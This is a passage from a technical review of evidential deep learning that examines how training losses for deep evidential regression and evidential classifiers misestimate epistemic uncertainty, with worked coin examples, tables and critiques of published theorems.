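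The main part of the loss averages the probability density at the observed outcome y over μ and σ², then takes the negative logarithm. The averaged distribution is a Student-t, which resembles a Gaussian with heavier tails. It has centre γ, squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να) and 2α degrees of freedom, where more degrees of freedom mean lighter tails. A preprint by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) swaps the squared scale and the degrees of freedom, giving 2α as the scale.

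The other part is a penalty, |y − γ|(2ν + α), multiplied by a weight λ. It is meant to lower the evidence where predictions are wrong. Evidential classifiers use the KL divergence from a uniform distribution for this purpose, but the divergence from a normal-inverse-gamma distribution with zero evidence is undefined. When Amini and colleagues replaced zero with a small constant, the results depended heavily on the constant. Meinert and Lavin object that the natural count of virtual measurements is ν + 2α, not 2ν + α, though this does not affect the problem described below.

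Amini and colleagues compared their method with dropout and ensembles on nine small benchmark data sets. Its log loss was the best or statistically tied for the best, and it was roughly three to four times as fast. When they trained it to estimate depth at every pixel of indoor photographs, a prediction took 0.003 seconds, compared with 0.010 for an ensemble of five networks.

### One fit, many divisions of the variance

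The Student-t distribution depends on ν and β only through the combination c = β(1 + ν)/ν. Its squared scale is c/α, so the network's four outputs determine only three numbers: γ, α and c. Substituting c into the loss makes ν cancel, leaving

−α log(2c) + (α + ½) log((y − γ)² + 2c) + a term that depends only on α.

Meinert and Lavin described this fault in 2021, and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) examined its effect on training. A change in β can offset any change in ν. The table shows three such pairs of ν and β with α = 2 and c = 2, for an outcome one unit away from γ and a penalty weight of 0.01.

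| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Loss without penalty | Penalty before weighting | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 1.539 | 202 | 3.559 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.539 | 4 | 1.579 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 1.539 | 2.02 | 1.559 |

All three rows fit the data equally well. The total variance, c/(α − 1), is 2 in each, and the epistemic share is 1/(1 + ν). The likelihood determines the total but not the epistemic share. A safety margin of two epistemic standard deviations would be 0.28 in the first row and 2.8 in the last.

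More data does not help, because the three rows give the same density at every possible outcome and therefore the same loss on any data set. An outcome can differ from γ because μ differs from γ or because of noise, and a single outcome shows only the sum of the two differences. If several outcomes shared one draw of μ, they would tend to miss γ in the same direction, which would reveal the variance of μ. But the loss scores each outcome separately, as if each had its own draw of μ.

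A network might still settle on one division because its layers or starting weights make some values of ν easier to reach. Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 points, changing only the random starting weights. With an inner loss and no penalty, the learned parameters varied widely from run to run, as expected from the tie.

Because log loss is identical in all three rows of the table, a good log loss on a benchmark is evidence only about the total variance. Amini and colleagues also tested calibration on the depth task, using intervals built from the epistemic uncertainty. The evidential model's calibration error was 0.033, compared with 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. But an interval must allow for noise as well as ignorance to contain the right share of outcomes. Unless the noise is negligible, an epistemic variance that gives calibrated intervals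 on its own must include some of the noise.

### Where the penalty leads

The penalty does differ between the rows, and it is lowest for the smallest ν. The total loss keeps falling as ν approaches zero and β shrinks with it. In the limit, the aleatoric variance is zero and the network counts all the noise as epistemic uncertainty. This is the opposite of the Bayesian answer for a large data set, where ν is large and nearly all the remaining variance is aleatoric. Meinert and Lavin point out that optimisers do not reach this limit in practice, because the calculation becomes numerically unstable.

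The limit is the same for any positive λ, but λ affects how far a network moves towards it before training stops. Amini and colleagues found that the epistemic uncertainty far from the training data decayed to zero as they reduced λ. They set λ to 0.01 for a toy problem and 0.1 for depth estimation. In a reply to reviewers, they agreed that the method does not guarantee high epistemic uncertainty far from the data, and that the penalty responds to evidence for a wrong answer rather than to a lack of evidence.

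Meinert and colleagues repeated the toy problem to see which parameter values training reaches. They drew 1,000 points from the curve y = x³ for x between −4 and 4, added noise with a standard deviation of 3, and trained 50 networks for 500 epochs. The Student-t scale was close to 3, as it should be. The estimated aleatoric standard deviation should also have been 3 at every input, but it peaked at about 0.7. α settled near 2, far below the value that such dense data would justify.

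With a scale of 3 and α = 2, the total variance is 18. An aleatoric standard deviation of 0.7 contributes a variance of only about 0.5, leaving more than 17 as epistemic variance at inputs surrounded by training data. So the networks had moved most of the way towards the limit, and their outputs represented almost all of the known noise as epistemic uncertainty.

### Why the uncertainty still looks right

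Despite this, the networks in the toy problem gave higher epistemic uncertainty outside the range of the training data than inside it, as Amini and colleagues had found. Meinert and colleagues attribute such useful patterns to how training proceeds. The penalty pushes ν down with a gradient proportional to the current error, so in the first epochs ν falls faster in regions where errors are larger. As the fit improves, this gradient shrinks, and ν stays close to the value it reached early on.

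The final ν therefore mostly reflects how quickly the network learned each region. The network often learns regions with few data or complicated patterns slowly, so ranking regions by their reported uncertainty can be sensible. But ν does not count measurements, and Meinert and colleagues conclude that only relative differences in the reported uncertainty are meaningful.

The link between ν and β also prevents ν from collapsing too soon. While errors are large, a wider distribution gives a higher likelihood, and lowering ν widens it. Once the distribution is too wide, lowering ν further reduces the likelihood until the other parameters have brought the width back to about 3. After that, ν drifts towards zero with β compensating, but slowly, because the errors are now small. When Meinert and colleagues instead attached the penalty to a likelihood that did not contain ν, ordinary optimisers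 quickly drove ν to zero, even with a very small λ.

The formulas suggest another reason for the good rankings. When ν is small, the epistemic standard deviation is about √(α/(α − 1)) times the Student-t scale, or about 1.4 times for α = 2. If α varies little, ranking inputs by epistemic uncertainty is then almost the same as ranking them by total predicted spread, which is a reasonable way to find likely errors, whatever their cause.

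Meinert and colleagues found this in the depth task, where the reported epistemic uncertainty was nearly equivalent to the Student-t scale. They then trained a plain Gaussian network with no second-order distribution. Between 26,000 and 45,000 training iterations, its predicted standard deviation became less well calibrated but better at separating indoor photographs from unfamiliar outdoor driving scenes. They speculate that the predicted spread greatly exceeds the noise wherever the model fits badly, so it can indicate model error when the noise is low.

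The epistemic uncertainty estimate is a poor sign of model error when noise varies between inputs. In another simulation, Meinert and colleagues used a flat signal with one narrow spike, and made the noise variance 100 times larger to the right of the spike than to the left. The network could not fit the spike, so its epistemic uncertainty should have been high at the spike and similar on both sides of it. With the original penalty, the estimate was lopsided, because noise also causes large errors, which lower ν.

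Meinert and colleagues still consider the method valuable in systems that pass a decision to a person when uncertainty is high, since the exact uncertainty value matters less there. Such a system needs only a ranking of inputs by uncertainty and a threshold, unlike a proof that relies on a bound on the model's error.

### Dirichlet, normal-inverse-gamma and gamma outputs

Jürgens and colleagues place this fault within a more general result, their Theorem 3.2, on inner losses without a penalty. The averaged prediction does not determine the parameters of the second-order distribution for Dirichlet outputs, because the average depends only on the ratios between the parameters, or for normal-inverse-gamma outputs, because of the tie between ν and β. In both cases, a single best fit to the data is compatible with many amounts of epistemic uncertainty.

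Networks that predict counts can avoid this problem by outputting a gamma distribution. The first-order prediction is a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of independent events in a fixed period, whose variance equals its mean. The second-order prediction is a gamma distribution over the mean rate, with parameters α and β (unrelated to those above). Averaging over the rate gives a negative binomial distribution, which is different for each pair (α, β). With enough data, a single pair therefore minimizes the loss.

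That pair still does not measure ignorance. The rate has a mean of α/β and a variance of α/β², and the variance of the counts is the sum of the two. Suppose an ambulance service gets an average of 4 calls an hour, with a variance of 6 because the rate changes with the weather, which is not among the model's inputs. Matching these figures requires α = 8 and β = 2, so the network's epistemic variance would be 2. It would still be 2 after a million hours of data, when hardly any doubt remained about the average rate. For this model the effect of the weather is aleatoric, because more data of the same kind would not remove it.

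The opposite error is also possible. Suppose that the calls follow a Poisson distribution with a rate of 4, and that the service has recorded only 20 hours. If the variance of those 20 counts is no larger than their mean, the best fit has no variance in the rate, even though the estimated rate has a standard error of about 0.45. The network has learned how much more the counts vary than Poisson counts would, which is a property of the outcomes. Jürgens and colleagues conclude more generally that the best negative binomial fit does not guarantee that the gamma distribution matches the spread of predictions from retraining on fresh data.

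### Corrections to the loss

The likelihood does not determine ν, so any correction must use something besides it. If the correction adds information about how much the data constrain the estimate, the epistemic variance could become meaningful. A convention would give the loss a unique solution, but the size of the epistemic variance would then come from the convention.

Meinert and Lavin remove one of the four outputs by requiring 2α = rν, where r is a constant that the user chooses. They argue that the ratio between the numbers of virtual measurements of the mean and of the variance should not vary wildly. The likelihood can then determine the other three outputs, so no penalty is needed. In the worked example, where α = 2, r = 1 gives ν = 4 and an epistemic variance of 0.4, while r = 4 gives ν = 1 and an epistemic variance of 1, with the same fit. Meinert and Lavin acknowledge that their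 method loses the overall scale of the uncertainties, and advise users who need it to rescale the predictions afterwards.

The data do influence the ranking in this version, but through the tails of the Student-t distribution, since heavier tails mean a smaller α and hence a smaller ν. The tails are hard to estimate because most outcomes fall near the centre, where Meinert and Lavin show that distributions with 2 and 5 degrees of freedom look very similar after rescaling.

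They tested the method on 300 points scattered around a circle, with fewer points on one side. Across 100 networks, the evidence tended to be lower on the sparse side, as intended, though not in every network. With fewer points the networks overfitted, and with more points the evidence became high everywhere. The lower evidence on the sparse side is encouraging for the ranking, but the network could only output between 3 and 13 virtual measurements of the variance, so the range of the evidence was partly fixed in advance.

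The later paper by Meinert and colleagues keeps ν free and redefines the aleatoric uncertainty as the Student-t scale and the epistemic uncertainty as 1/√ν. It also divides the error by the predicted scale before applying the penalty, so that noise alone no longer lowers the evidence. A variant of this loss, with a Gaussian in place of the Student-t distribution, made the epistemic uncertainty around the spike symmetric. Amini and colleagues had tried a similar standardised penalty and reported that it separated the two uncertainties better on data with a noisy centre.

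Dividing the error by the scale does not usefully break the tie. The scale is the same for all the tied values of ν and β, so the penalty is still lowest at ν = 0. The Gaussian variant has the same minimum, and its results varied more between runs. In both cases, the useful values of ν come from stopping training before it reaches the minimum. Meinert and colleagues say they cannot fix the underlying problem.

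Another option is to add an entropy term that rewards wide second-order distributions, as many evidential classifiers do. Jürgens and colleagues observe that when several parameter settings fit equally well, such a term just selects one of them. We can work out which one from their entropy formula. For a given fit, the entropy of the normal-inverse-gamma distribution depends on ν through log ν − 1.5 log(1 + ν), which is largest at ν = 2. The epistemic variance is then a third of the total at every input and for every data set, whatever positive weight the term has, provided the loss still has a minimum. If the distribution is written in terms of the standard deviation σ instead of the variance σ², the same calculation gives ν = 1 and a share of one half, although the choice between σ and σ² should not affect the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

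Outer losses, which score each possible Gaussian and then average the scores, have no such tie. The averaged log loss contains the term 1/(2ν), so increasing ν always lowers the loss, and without a penalty the epistemic variance shrinks towards zero. Jürgens and colleagues saw ν grow during training in this case. Their entropy term, with weight λ, adds (λ/2) log ν, and the sum of the two terms is smallest at ν = 1/λ. With λ = 0.01, the network should therefore give ν = 100 virtual measurements at every input, regardless of the size of the training set. The same happens in belief matching for classifiers, where each label also counts as 1/λ observations.

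The natural posterior network computes its evidence from the density of the training data at the input's features. Ulmer and colleagues describe a regression version, in which this evidence determines the parameters of the normal-inverse-gamma distribution. Here the data influence where ν is high, but the scale of the learned features still affects how high it is, as it does for classifiers. This correction, too, is therefore more useful for ranking inputs by epistemic uncertainty than for measuring that uncertainty.

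*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) shows that the gradient of the loss falls to zero in regions of high uncertainty, which can stall learning, and adds a term to restart it. This helps the network fit examples in those regions, but a better fit does not by itself determine how to divide the variance between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues list further variants that use new penalties or mixtures of several normal-inverse-gamma distributions. If the likelihood stays the same, a new penalty can only affect which fit the network learns among those that the data do not distinguish.

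The underlying formulas still appear in recent work. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), which predicts the responses of single cells, presents the version for several outputs, in which a covariance matrix replaces the single noise variance. Meinert and Lavin had already shown that in this version, too, the likelihood determines only the product of the matrix and a factor containing the virtual count, not the two separately.

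## What the training losses reward: the mathematical results

If training worked perfectly, a network would output the distribution with the lowest possible loss. For many evidential losses, this distribution has an exact formula. The coin example from the first section, which corresponds to a network that sees the same input repeatedly, is enough for most of the argument. Bayes' rule gives the correct answer for comparison.

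### Two requirements

In 2022 Bengs and colleagues proposed two requirements for a loss in this setting. They consider the second-order distribution that minimises the average loss over N tosses:

- its expected uncertainty must never rise as N grows, and must fall at some point;
- as N grows without limit, it must converge to certainty about the true probability of heads.

"Expected" means averaged over possible sequences of tosses, since a single surprising toss can reasonably make a forecaster less certain.

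A loss must meet both requirements to give the right amount of uncertainty, but meeting them is not enough. For example, a forecaster who counted every toss twice would still approach certainty as the tosses accumulated, but after five heads in ten tosses would report Beta(11, 11), with a standard deviation of 0.104 instead of the correct 0.139.

### Without a penalty, certainty always wins

Bengs and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that an unpenalized outer loss (one that averages after scoring) fails the first requirement whenever the underlying score is convex, as the log loss and the squared error are.

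The proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, the value at an average is never larger than the average of the values. So if a forecaster reports a distribution Q with mean m, then for any outcome y,

loss(m, y) ≤ average over Q of loss(θ, y).

The left side is the loss of a forecaster who is certain that the probability of heads is m. The inequality holds for both heads and tails, so it holds for any sequence of tosses. Moving all the belief to the mean therefore never raises the loss, and with the log loss or the squared error it lowers the loss unless Q was already a single point. The loss is lowest when the forecaster is certain that the probability of heads equals the observed frequency. That forecaster's uncertainty is zero after any number of tosses, so it cannot fall as tosses accumulate.

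For example, suppose ten coin tosses give five heads. The Bayesian answer, Beta(6, 6), has an average log loss of 0.737 per toss. The loss falls to 0.697 for Beta(60, 60) and to 0.693, the lowest possible value, for certainty that the coin is fair. After a single toss that lands heads, certainty that the coin always lands heads gives the lowest possible loss, zero.

Bengs and colleagues explain this by interpreting the averaged loss as the loss of a forecaster who draws a forecast at random from Q. That forecaster would do better by announcing the mean of Q every time. Randomizing also does worse when someone guesses outcomes instead of forecasting probabilities. Suppose someone believes that a coin lands heads 70% of the time and guesses heads at random in 70% of the tosses. They will be wrong 42% of the time, compared with 30% if they always guess heads. A person who wants few errors would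 therefore do best to always guess heads, which hides their uncertainty about the toss.

A Dirichlet distribution with finite parameters cannot represent complete certainty, so the loss has no minimum among Dirichlet distributions, and the evidence keeps growing until training stops.

Jürgens and colleagues generalise the result to regression and counts in their Theorem 3.3. Without a penalty, the second-order distribution that minimises an outer loss puts all its probability on one first-order prediction, whereas with an inner loss, many distributions expressing different amounts of uncertainty usually reach the same minimum loss.

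### With a penalty, the trainer sets the width

Bengs and colleagues argued that the usual penalty, λ times the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, does not help. If λ is too large, the best distribution does not converge to certainty, so the loss fails the second requirement (their Theorem 2). If λ is too small, the best distribution is certain at every sample size, so the loss fails the first (their Theorem 3).

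Shen and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly take the entropy of a distribution concentrated on a single point to be 0. For a continuous distribution, the entropy falls without limit as the distribution narrows to a point, so complete certainty carries an infinite penalty and cannot be the best report for any positive λ. Theorem 3 therefore does not hold as stated. A stronger form of Theorem 2's conclusion still holds, because Shen and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 gives the best distribution exactly.

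For belief matching, the derivation follows the one already given for a single label. Let η_k be the true probability of class k at some input, q the predicted distribution over probability vectors π, and p the prior. The loss averaged over the labels at that input is

E_q[−Σ η_k log π_k] + λ KL(q ‖ p).

Apart from a constant, this equals λ KL(q ‖ p\*), where p\* is the distribution proportional to p(π) multiplied by the product of the terms π_k^(η_k/λ). A KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best report is p\* itself. With a uniform prior, p\* is the Dirichlet distribution with parameters

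α_k = 1 + η_k/λ.

The size of the training set does not appear in this formula. For a coin, the same calculation works for any finite number of tosses if η_k is the observed frequency. With λ = 0.1 and half of the tosses landing heads, the best report is Beta(6, 6) however many tosses there are. The table compares it with the Bayesian answer from a uniform prior.

| Tosses, half of them heads | Bayesian answer | Its standard deviation | Best report with λ = 0.1 | Its standard deviation |
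|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Beta(2, 2) | 0.224 | Beta(6, 6) | 0.139 |
| 10 | Beta(6, 6) | 0.139 | Beta(6, 6) | 0.139 |
| 100 | Beta(51, 51) | 0.049 | Beta(6, 6) | 0.139 |
| 1,000,000 | Beta(500001, 500001) | 0.0005 | Beta(6, 6) | 0.139 |

The two answers agree only at ten tosses, because 1/λ is 10. The trainer would have to know the amount of relevant data in advance and set λ accordingly.

The first requirement also fails in this example. After one toss of a fair coin, the best report is Beta(11, 1) or Beta(1, 11), with a standard deviation of 0.077. Two tosses give one head and one tail half the time, and the best report is then Beta(6, 6), with a standard deviation of 0.139. Otherwise the report is the same as after one toss. The expected uncertainty therefore rises with the second toss, whether measured by standard deviation, entropy or mutual information. Vacuity stays at 0.167 throughout.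 So the conclusion of Theorem 3 is true here, although its proof is not valid.

### What the scores measure at the optimum

The formula implies that, after perfect training, the Dirichlet parameters always add up to K + 1/λ, where K is the number of classes. Vacuity, one of the usual scores of epistemic uncertainty, is therefore the same at every input from the training distribution, including rare ones. Any differences in a real network's vacuity among these inputs come from imperfect training or limited flexibility.

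The standard deviation varies between inputs according to how random the outcome is. With λ = 0.1, it is 0.139 for a fair coin. For a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, the best report is Beta(1.5, 10.5), with a standard deviation of 0.092. The second coin therefore gets the lower epistemic uncertainty even if the data contain equally many tosses of each. The mean of its distribution is 12.5% instead of the correct 5%, because the penalty pulls it towards one half.

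Shen and colleagues point out that the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the average entropy, also depends on λ. For a fair coin, this entropy should be 0.693. At the optimum it is 0.553 with λ = 1, 0.653 with λ = 0.1 and 0.688 with λ = 0.01. A small λ nearly removes this error and the error in the mean, but it also makes the reported epistemic uncertainty very small everywhere in the training distribution.

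The width also depends on the choice of loss. For the coin that lands heads 5% of the time, now with λ = 0.01, the best distribution has a standard deviation of 0.023 under the log loss and 0.040 under the squared error with the same kind of penalty. Bengs and colleagues object to this because a forecaster's knowledge of a coin should not depend on how someone scores the forecasts.

Shen and colleagues also prove the result for other kinds of outcome, including regression with an outer loss, where λ again sets the number of virtual measurements. The result does not cover the loss used by Amini and colleagues, which is an inner loss.

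### Why more data makes no difference

A more general argument applies to the coin under any loss that averages a fixed score over the examples. If a fraction f of the tosses landed heads, the average loss of a report Q is

f × loss(Q, heads) + (1 − f) × loss(Q, tails).

The function to minimise depends on the data only through f. Five heads in ten tosses and 500,000 heads in a million therefore give the same best reports. Bengs and colleagues similarly observe that a single outcome is not enough to judge a second-order report. A nearly uniform distribution is reasonable after two tosses but not after a million, yet the loss for each toss does not depend on the number of tosses.

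This argument also applies to losses outside the scope of Theorem 5.1, including the original loss of Sensoy and colleagues, whose penalty leaves out evidence for the true class. With the penalty at full weight, the best report for a coin that landed heads in half of its tosses is approximately Beta(1.12, 1.12). Its standard deviation is 0.278, only slightly below the 0.289 that represents having seen no tosses, and it remains there even after a million tosses. Since this loss sets no limit on the evidence where the labels agree, it leads a predictor to report disagreement among the labels as lack of knowledge.

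### One penalty for the whole data set

The penalty would work for the coin if it applied once to the whole data set. Bengs and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker that a Bayesian posterior minimises the sum of the averaged log losses plus a single KL divergence from the prior. For the coin with a uniform prior, this gives the correct posterior, Beta(1 + heads, 1 + tails). As tosses accumulate, the sum of the losses grows but the penalty is still counted only once, so the data gradually outweigh the prior. An evidential loss adds the penalty again for every example, so the balance between the data and the prior never changes.

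Setting λ = 1/N in the usual loss has the same effect. Bengs and colleagues mention making λ decrease with the sample size, but object that someone would then be controlling the uncertainty from outside. The objection is not serious for a single coin, because Bayes' rule requires λ = 1/N. It is more serious for a network, where the evidence for each input should depend on how many training examples bear on that input. With 50,000 training photographs of many different things, λ = 1/50,000 would give every familiar photograph 50,000 units of evidence, as if the whole training set consisted of labels for that one photograph.

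The difference between the two penalties also affects how to interpret a simulation in the 2022 paper. Bengs and colleagues searched for the best distribution under the squared error for simulated coins. They divided the range of probabilities into 1,000 bins and measured the distribution's entropy in bits, which runs from 0 for certainty to about 10 for total ignorance. For a fair coin with λ = 0.1, the entropy fell from 7.4 after ten tosses to 1.6 after 100,000. Applying the penalty to every example, as in the loss they define, would have kept the entropy above 9 throughout.

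Nearly all the reported values with λ of at least 0.1 match what a single penalty for the whole data set would give. They depend almost entirely on N/λ. For example, 100 tosses with λ = 0.1 and 10,000 tosses with λ = 10 both give 6.53 bits. The simulation therefore appears to have used a different loss from the one in the theorems, so the falling entropies are not evidence against the theorems.

### What Theorem 5.1 assumes

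The theorem of Shen and colleagues describes an ideal case. It assumes that:

- the loss measures the divergence from the prediction to the target, the "reverse" direction that most of the methods use;
- the network can output any parameters at any input;
- the average runs over the whole population of inputs and labels, as if the training set were infinite;
- training reaches the lowest possible loss.

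Real training satisfies none of the last three assumptions exactly. Suppose each photograph appears once with one label, and the network is flexible enough to treat every photograph separately. The training loss is then lowest when the network outputs the target for that single label, (1 + 1/λ, 1, …, 1), rather than a target based on the true probabilities. Networks usually avoid this extreme because they give similar outputs for similar inputs and because training stops early. These effects can also make the evidence vary between inputs. But they do not determine how many observations the evidence should represent, so the proof gives no reason to expect the amount of evidence to be calibrated.

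The theorem does not cover inputs that the training distribution never produces. For those inputs, the density in a posterior network or the out-of-distribution examples used to train a prior network can still lower the evidence. Either kind of network could therefore separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones even if it assigned the same, arbitrarily chosen amount of evidence to every familiar input.

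In a proof about a learned dynamics model, low evidence could serve as a warning that the robot has left the region covered by its data. Inside that region, the width of the distribution at the optimum reflects λ and the noise, so the proof would need another source for a bound on the model's error.

### Why a single outcome cannot reveal a belief

The results so far concern particular losses, so a better loss might avoid their faults. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) examines whether any loss could do for second-order predictions what proper scoring rules do for ordinary forecasts.

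They imagine a forecaster whose true belief is the second-order distribution Q but who may report a different one, R. The forecaster expects the first-order distribution p to come from Q, and then the outcome Y to come from p. The expected loss of the report is

S(R, Q) = average over p from Q of the average over Y from p of L(R, Y).

The function S is called a second-order scoring rule. It is proper if no report does better than the honest one, so that S(R, Q) ≥ S(Q, Q) for every R and Q. It is strictly proper if every dishonest report does worse. Only a strictly proper rule gives the forecaster a reason to reveal the whole belief, including how wide it is.

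A short argument from this definition shows that no such rule exists. The loss L(R, Y) depends on the report and the outcome, but not on p. Averaging over p therefore leaves only the average probability of each outcome:

S(R, Q) = Σ m_y L(R, y), where m_y is the mean probability of y under Q.

The expected loss depends on the forecaster's belief only through its mean, so any given report has the same expected loss under two beliefs with the same mean.

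Suppose one forecaster is sure that a coin is fair. Another is sure that the coin has two heads or two tails, and considers these equally likely. Both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads, so they expect the same loss from any given report. Let A be the expected loss of reporting "surely fair", and B the expected loss of reporting "two heads or two tails". The first forecaster has a strict reason to be honest only if A is less than B, and the second only if B is less than A. These conditions contradict each other, so the loss cannot give both forecasters a strict reason to be honest.

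The argument holds for any loss formula that gives honest reports a finite expected loss. It applies equally to Beta(6, 6) and Beta(600, 600), which also have the same mean. The table shows the expected log loss of four reports for a forecaster whose average probability of heads is one half. The values are the same whichever of the four beliefs the forecaster holds.

| Report | Log loss of the mean | Averaged log loss | Averaged log loss with penalty, λ = 0.1 |
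|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that the coin is fair | 0.693 | 0.693 | infinite |
| Beta(600, 600) | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.976 |
| Beta(6, 6) | 0.693 | 0.737 | 0.793 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.693 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With the log loss of the mean, all four reports have the same loss, so this rule is proper but gives no incentive to report the right width. The averaged log loss is not proper, with or without the penalty. On its own, it is lowest for a report of certainty. Adding the penalty moves the minimum to Beta(6, 6), as the formula 1 + η_k/λ predicts. A forecaster with good grounds for Beta(600, 600) would then incur a loss of 0.976 for reporting it honestly, but only 0.793 for claiming to know much less.

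Two tosses of the same coin would distinguish the forecasters. The coin with two heads or two tails always gives matching results, while a fair coin gives them half the time. A loss that scores both tosses together can therefore reward the two beliefs differently, which is the idea behind training with several labels per input.

### A gap in the published theorem

Bengs and colleagues did not use this short argument for their main result. They claim in their Theorem 5.1 (not the Theorem 5.1 of Shen and colleagues) that a loss cannot be even weakly proper if it meets either of two conditions. The first, in part (i), is that the loss is almost continuous and is lower for one outcome than another exactly when the report's mean gives that outcome a higher probability. The wording is the same in the January 2023 preprint and the published version.

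Part (i) has a simple counterexample. For a coin, let the loss be the Brier score of the report's mean m, which is (1 − m)² after heads and m² after tails. This loss is continuous, and it is lower after heads exactly when m is higher, and lower after tails exactly when m is lower. It therefore meets the condition. If the forecaster's own mean is h, the expected loss is

h(1 − m)² + (1 − h)m² = (m − h)² + h(1 − h).

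The minimum is at m = h, so an honest report always attains it. The rule is therefore proper, contrary to part (i), but it is not strictly proper, because any other report with the same mean does equally well.

The proof fails at the step that chooses a belief to compare with certainty that the coin always lands tails. This step requires the belief's mean, m, to be positive and below a bound. The stated justification is continuity, but the bound itself depends on the belief. For the Brier score, the bound is m/2, and no positive m is less than m/2.

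Theorem 5.2(i), the corresponding part of their theorem for regression, has the same problem. It concerns losses that are lower exactly when the predicted mean is closer to the outcome. The squared error of the predicted mean is one such loss, and its expected value is lowest at the forecaster's own mean.

Part (ii) is sound for two classes, where its conditions imply that one report has a lower loss than another whatever the outcome. A forecaster who believes the report with the higher loss then has a reason to give the other one instead. The last column of the table shows this relationship between Beta(6, 6) and Beta(600, 600), and moving the mean of the first slightly below one half makes the pair meet the conditions exactly. Bengs and colleagues also show that the regression loss of Amini and colleagues meets a similar condition. The penalty in that loss grows with the evidence whenever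 the outcome differs from the prediction, so a forecaster who knew the mean exactly would do better to report some doubt.

The gap in part (i) does not affect the conclusion about faithful uncertainty, which needs strict propriety. Another theorem of Bengs and colleagues supports the short argument. It states that a rule is strictly proper only if the expected loss of an honest report is a strictly concave function of the belief, so that a mixture of two different beliefs has a higher expected loss than the average of their separate losses. Under a proper rule, this expected loss depends only on the mean, so it is the same for "surely fair", for "two heads or two tails" and for every mixture of the two. It is therefore not strictly concave, and the rule cannot be strictly proper.

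In the published version, Bengs and colleagues add that their results do not completely rule out a suitable loss. The short argument does rule one out among strictly proper losses that compare one report with one outcome. A suitable loss could still exist if it uses more information than a single outcome or is meant only to rank inputs.

### Does second-order learning need a prior?

Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data, which contain outcomes but no observed probabilities. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian, meaning that the learner starts from a prior, which influences how much uncertainty remains.

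The penalty in an evidential loss pulls predictions towards a distribution that resembles a prior. Bengs and colleagues distinguish this distribution from the prior in a Bayesian neural network. A Bayesian prior over the weights counts once for the whole data set. Because all the predictions depend on the same weights, it also determines how far evidence at one input affects the prediction at another. The evidential penalty applies separately at each training example and contains no information about how inputs are related.

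Shen and colleagues reply that the 2023 result has limited reach, because training can also minimise a KL divergence from a target second-order distribution. They are right when the target comes from outside the single label. If the trainer has many models, each model's prediction at an input is an observed probability vector. A loss can then compare the network's second-order distribution with a collection of these vectors instead of with a label, which makes a strictly proper scoring rule possible.

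The reply does not work for the usual evidential losses, although they are also KL divergences from a target. The observed label selects that target, so the loss is still a function of one report and one outcome. The last column of the table is such a loss, apart from a constant and a change of scale.

Shen and colleagues agree that something must represent uncertainty about the model itself, but they do not insist on a prior and suggest training models on random subsets of the data as one alternative. Jürgens and colleagues also propose a standard that needs no prior. Their reference distribution is the spread of predictions obtained by retraining on fresh data sets of the same size. "Necessarily Bayesian" is therefore a stronger claim than the mathematics supports. For the coin, all these approaches can give nearly the same answer after many tosses. They can differ considerably at an input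 with few similar examples, where the result depends on the prior or on how the retrained models extrapolate.

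## Simulations in which the right amount of uncertainty is known

Bayes' rule gives an exact answer for a coin but not for a network of realistic size. In a simulation, however, the researcher knows the process that generates the data and can draw as many training sets from it as needed. The researcher can therefore measure how much a network's prediction depends on its particular training set.

### Retraining as a standard

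Jürgens and colleagues use this idea to define the right answer. For an input x and a training set size N, they draw N fresh examples, train an ordinary first-order network on them, record its prediction at x, and repeat this many times. The distribution of these predictions is the reference distribution. A second-order network trained on one set of N examples should ideally output a distribution close to this one.

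They chose this standard because an evidential network is meant to express the uncertainty of a first-order predictor, which varies with the data it is trained on. For a coin, the first-order prediction is the fraction of heads. With ten tosses of a fair coin, that fraction has a standard deviation of 0.158, close to the 0.139 of the Bayesian posterior, Beta(6, 6). With 10,000 tosses, both standard deviations are 0.005.

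The two standards can also disagree badly. If the coin has two heads, every training set contains only heads, so every retrained predictor gives heads a probability of 1, and the reference distribution is a single point even when N is 1. One toss landing heads doesn't justify that certainty, and Bayes' rule with a uniform prior gives Beta(2, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.236. The reference distribution measures how much an estimate varies between data sets, which is not always the same as the uncertainty that remains after seeing one data set.

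The reference also depends on the model. A model that can only predict 1/2 has no spread, however biased the coin. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that the reference depends on the model family, the loss and the optimiser, and do not claim that it is the true epistemic uncertainty. They regard it as what one might expect from a second-order network that shares these choices with the first-order one. That is a reasonable test of evidential networks, whose designers offer them as a lower-compute replacement for training many networks. A safety proof needs a stronger standard, because it concerns the distance between the prediction and the truth.

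### The penalty as an uncertainty budget

Theorem 3.4 of Jürgens and colleagues concerns losses with the usual penalty, λ times the KL divergence from a fixed distribution such as the uniform one. It states that for any data-generating process, the trained second-order distribution differs from the reference for some λ and some input x. This is a modest claim, because another λ might still match the reference, and the λ in the theorem can be 0, for which an outer loss already leads to complete certainty.

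The proof relies on the fact that minimising a loss plus a penalty is equivalent to minimising the loss alone while keeping the total penalty below a limit determined by λ. The penalty here is the divergence from the uniform distribution, which grows with certainty, so the limit restricts certainty and puts a lower bound on the network's total entropy over the training examples. Jürgens and colleagues describe the limit the wrong way round, as a budget of epistemic uncertainty that the network cannot exceed. The idea of a budget still works for outer losses, since the rest of the loss pushes the network towards certainty until its total entropy reaches the lower bound. λ then fixes that total, whatever the size of the training set.

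An inner loss does not drive the network's reported epistemic uncertainty to its minimum. If the true probability at some input is one half, the uniform distribution minimizes both the log loss of the mean and the penalty. It is therefore the optimal prediction for every positive λ, even after a million examples.

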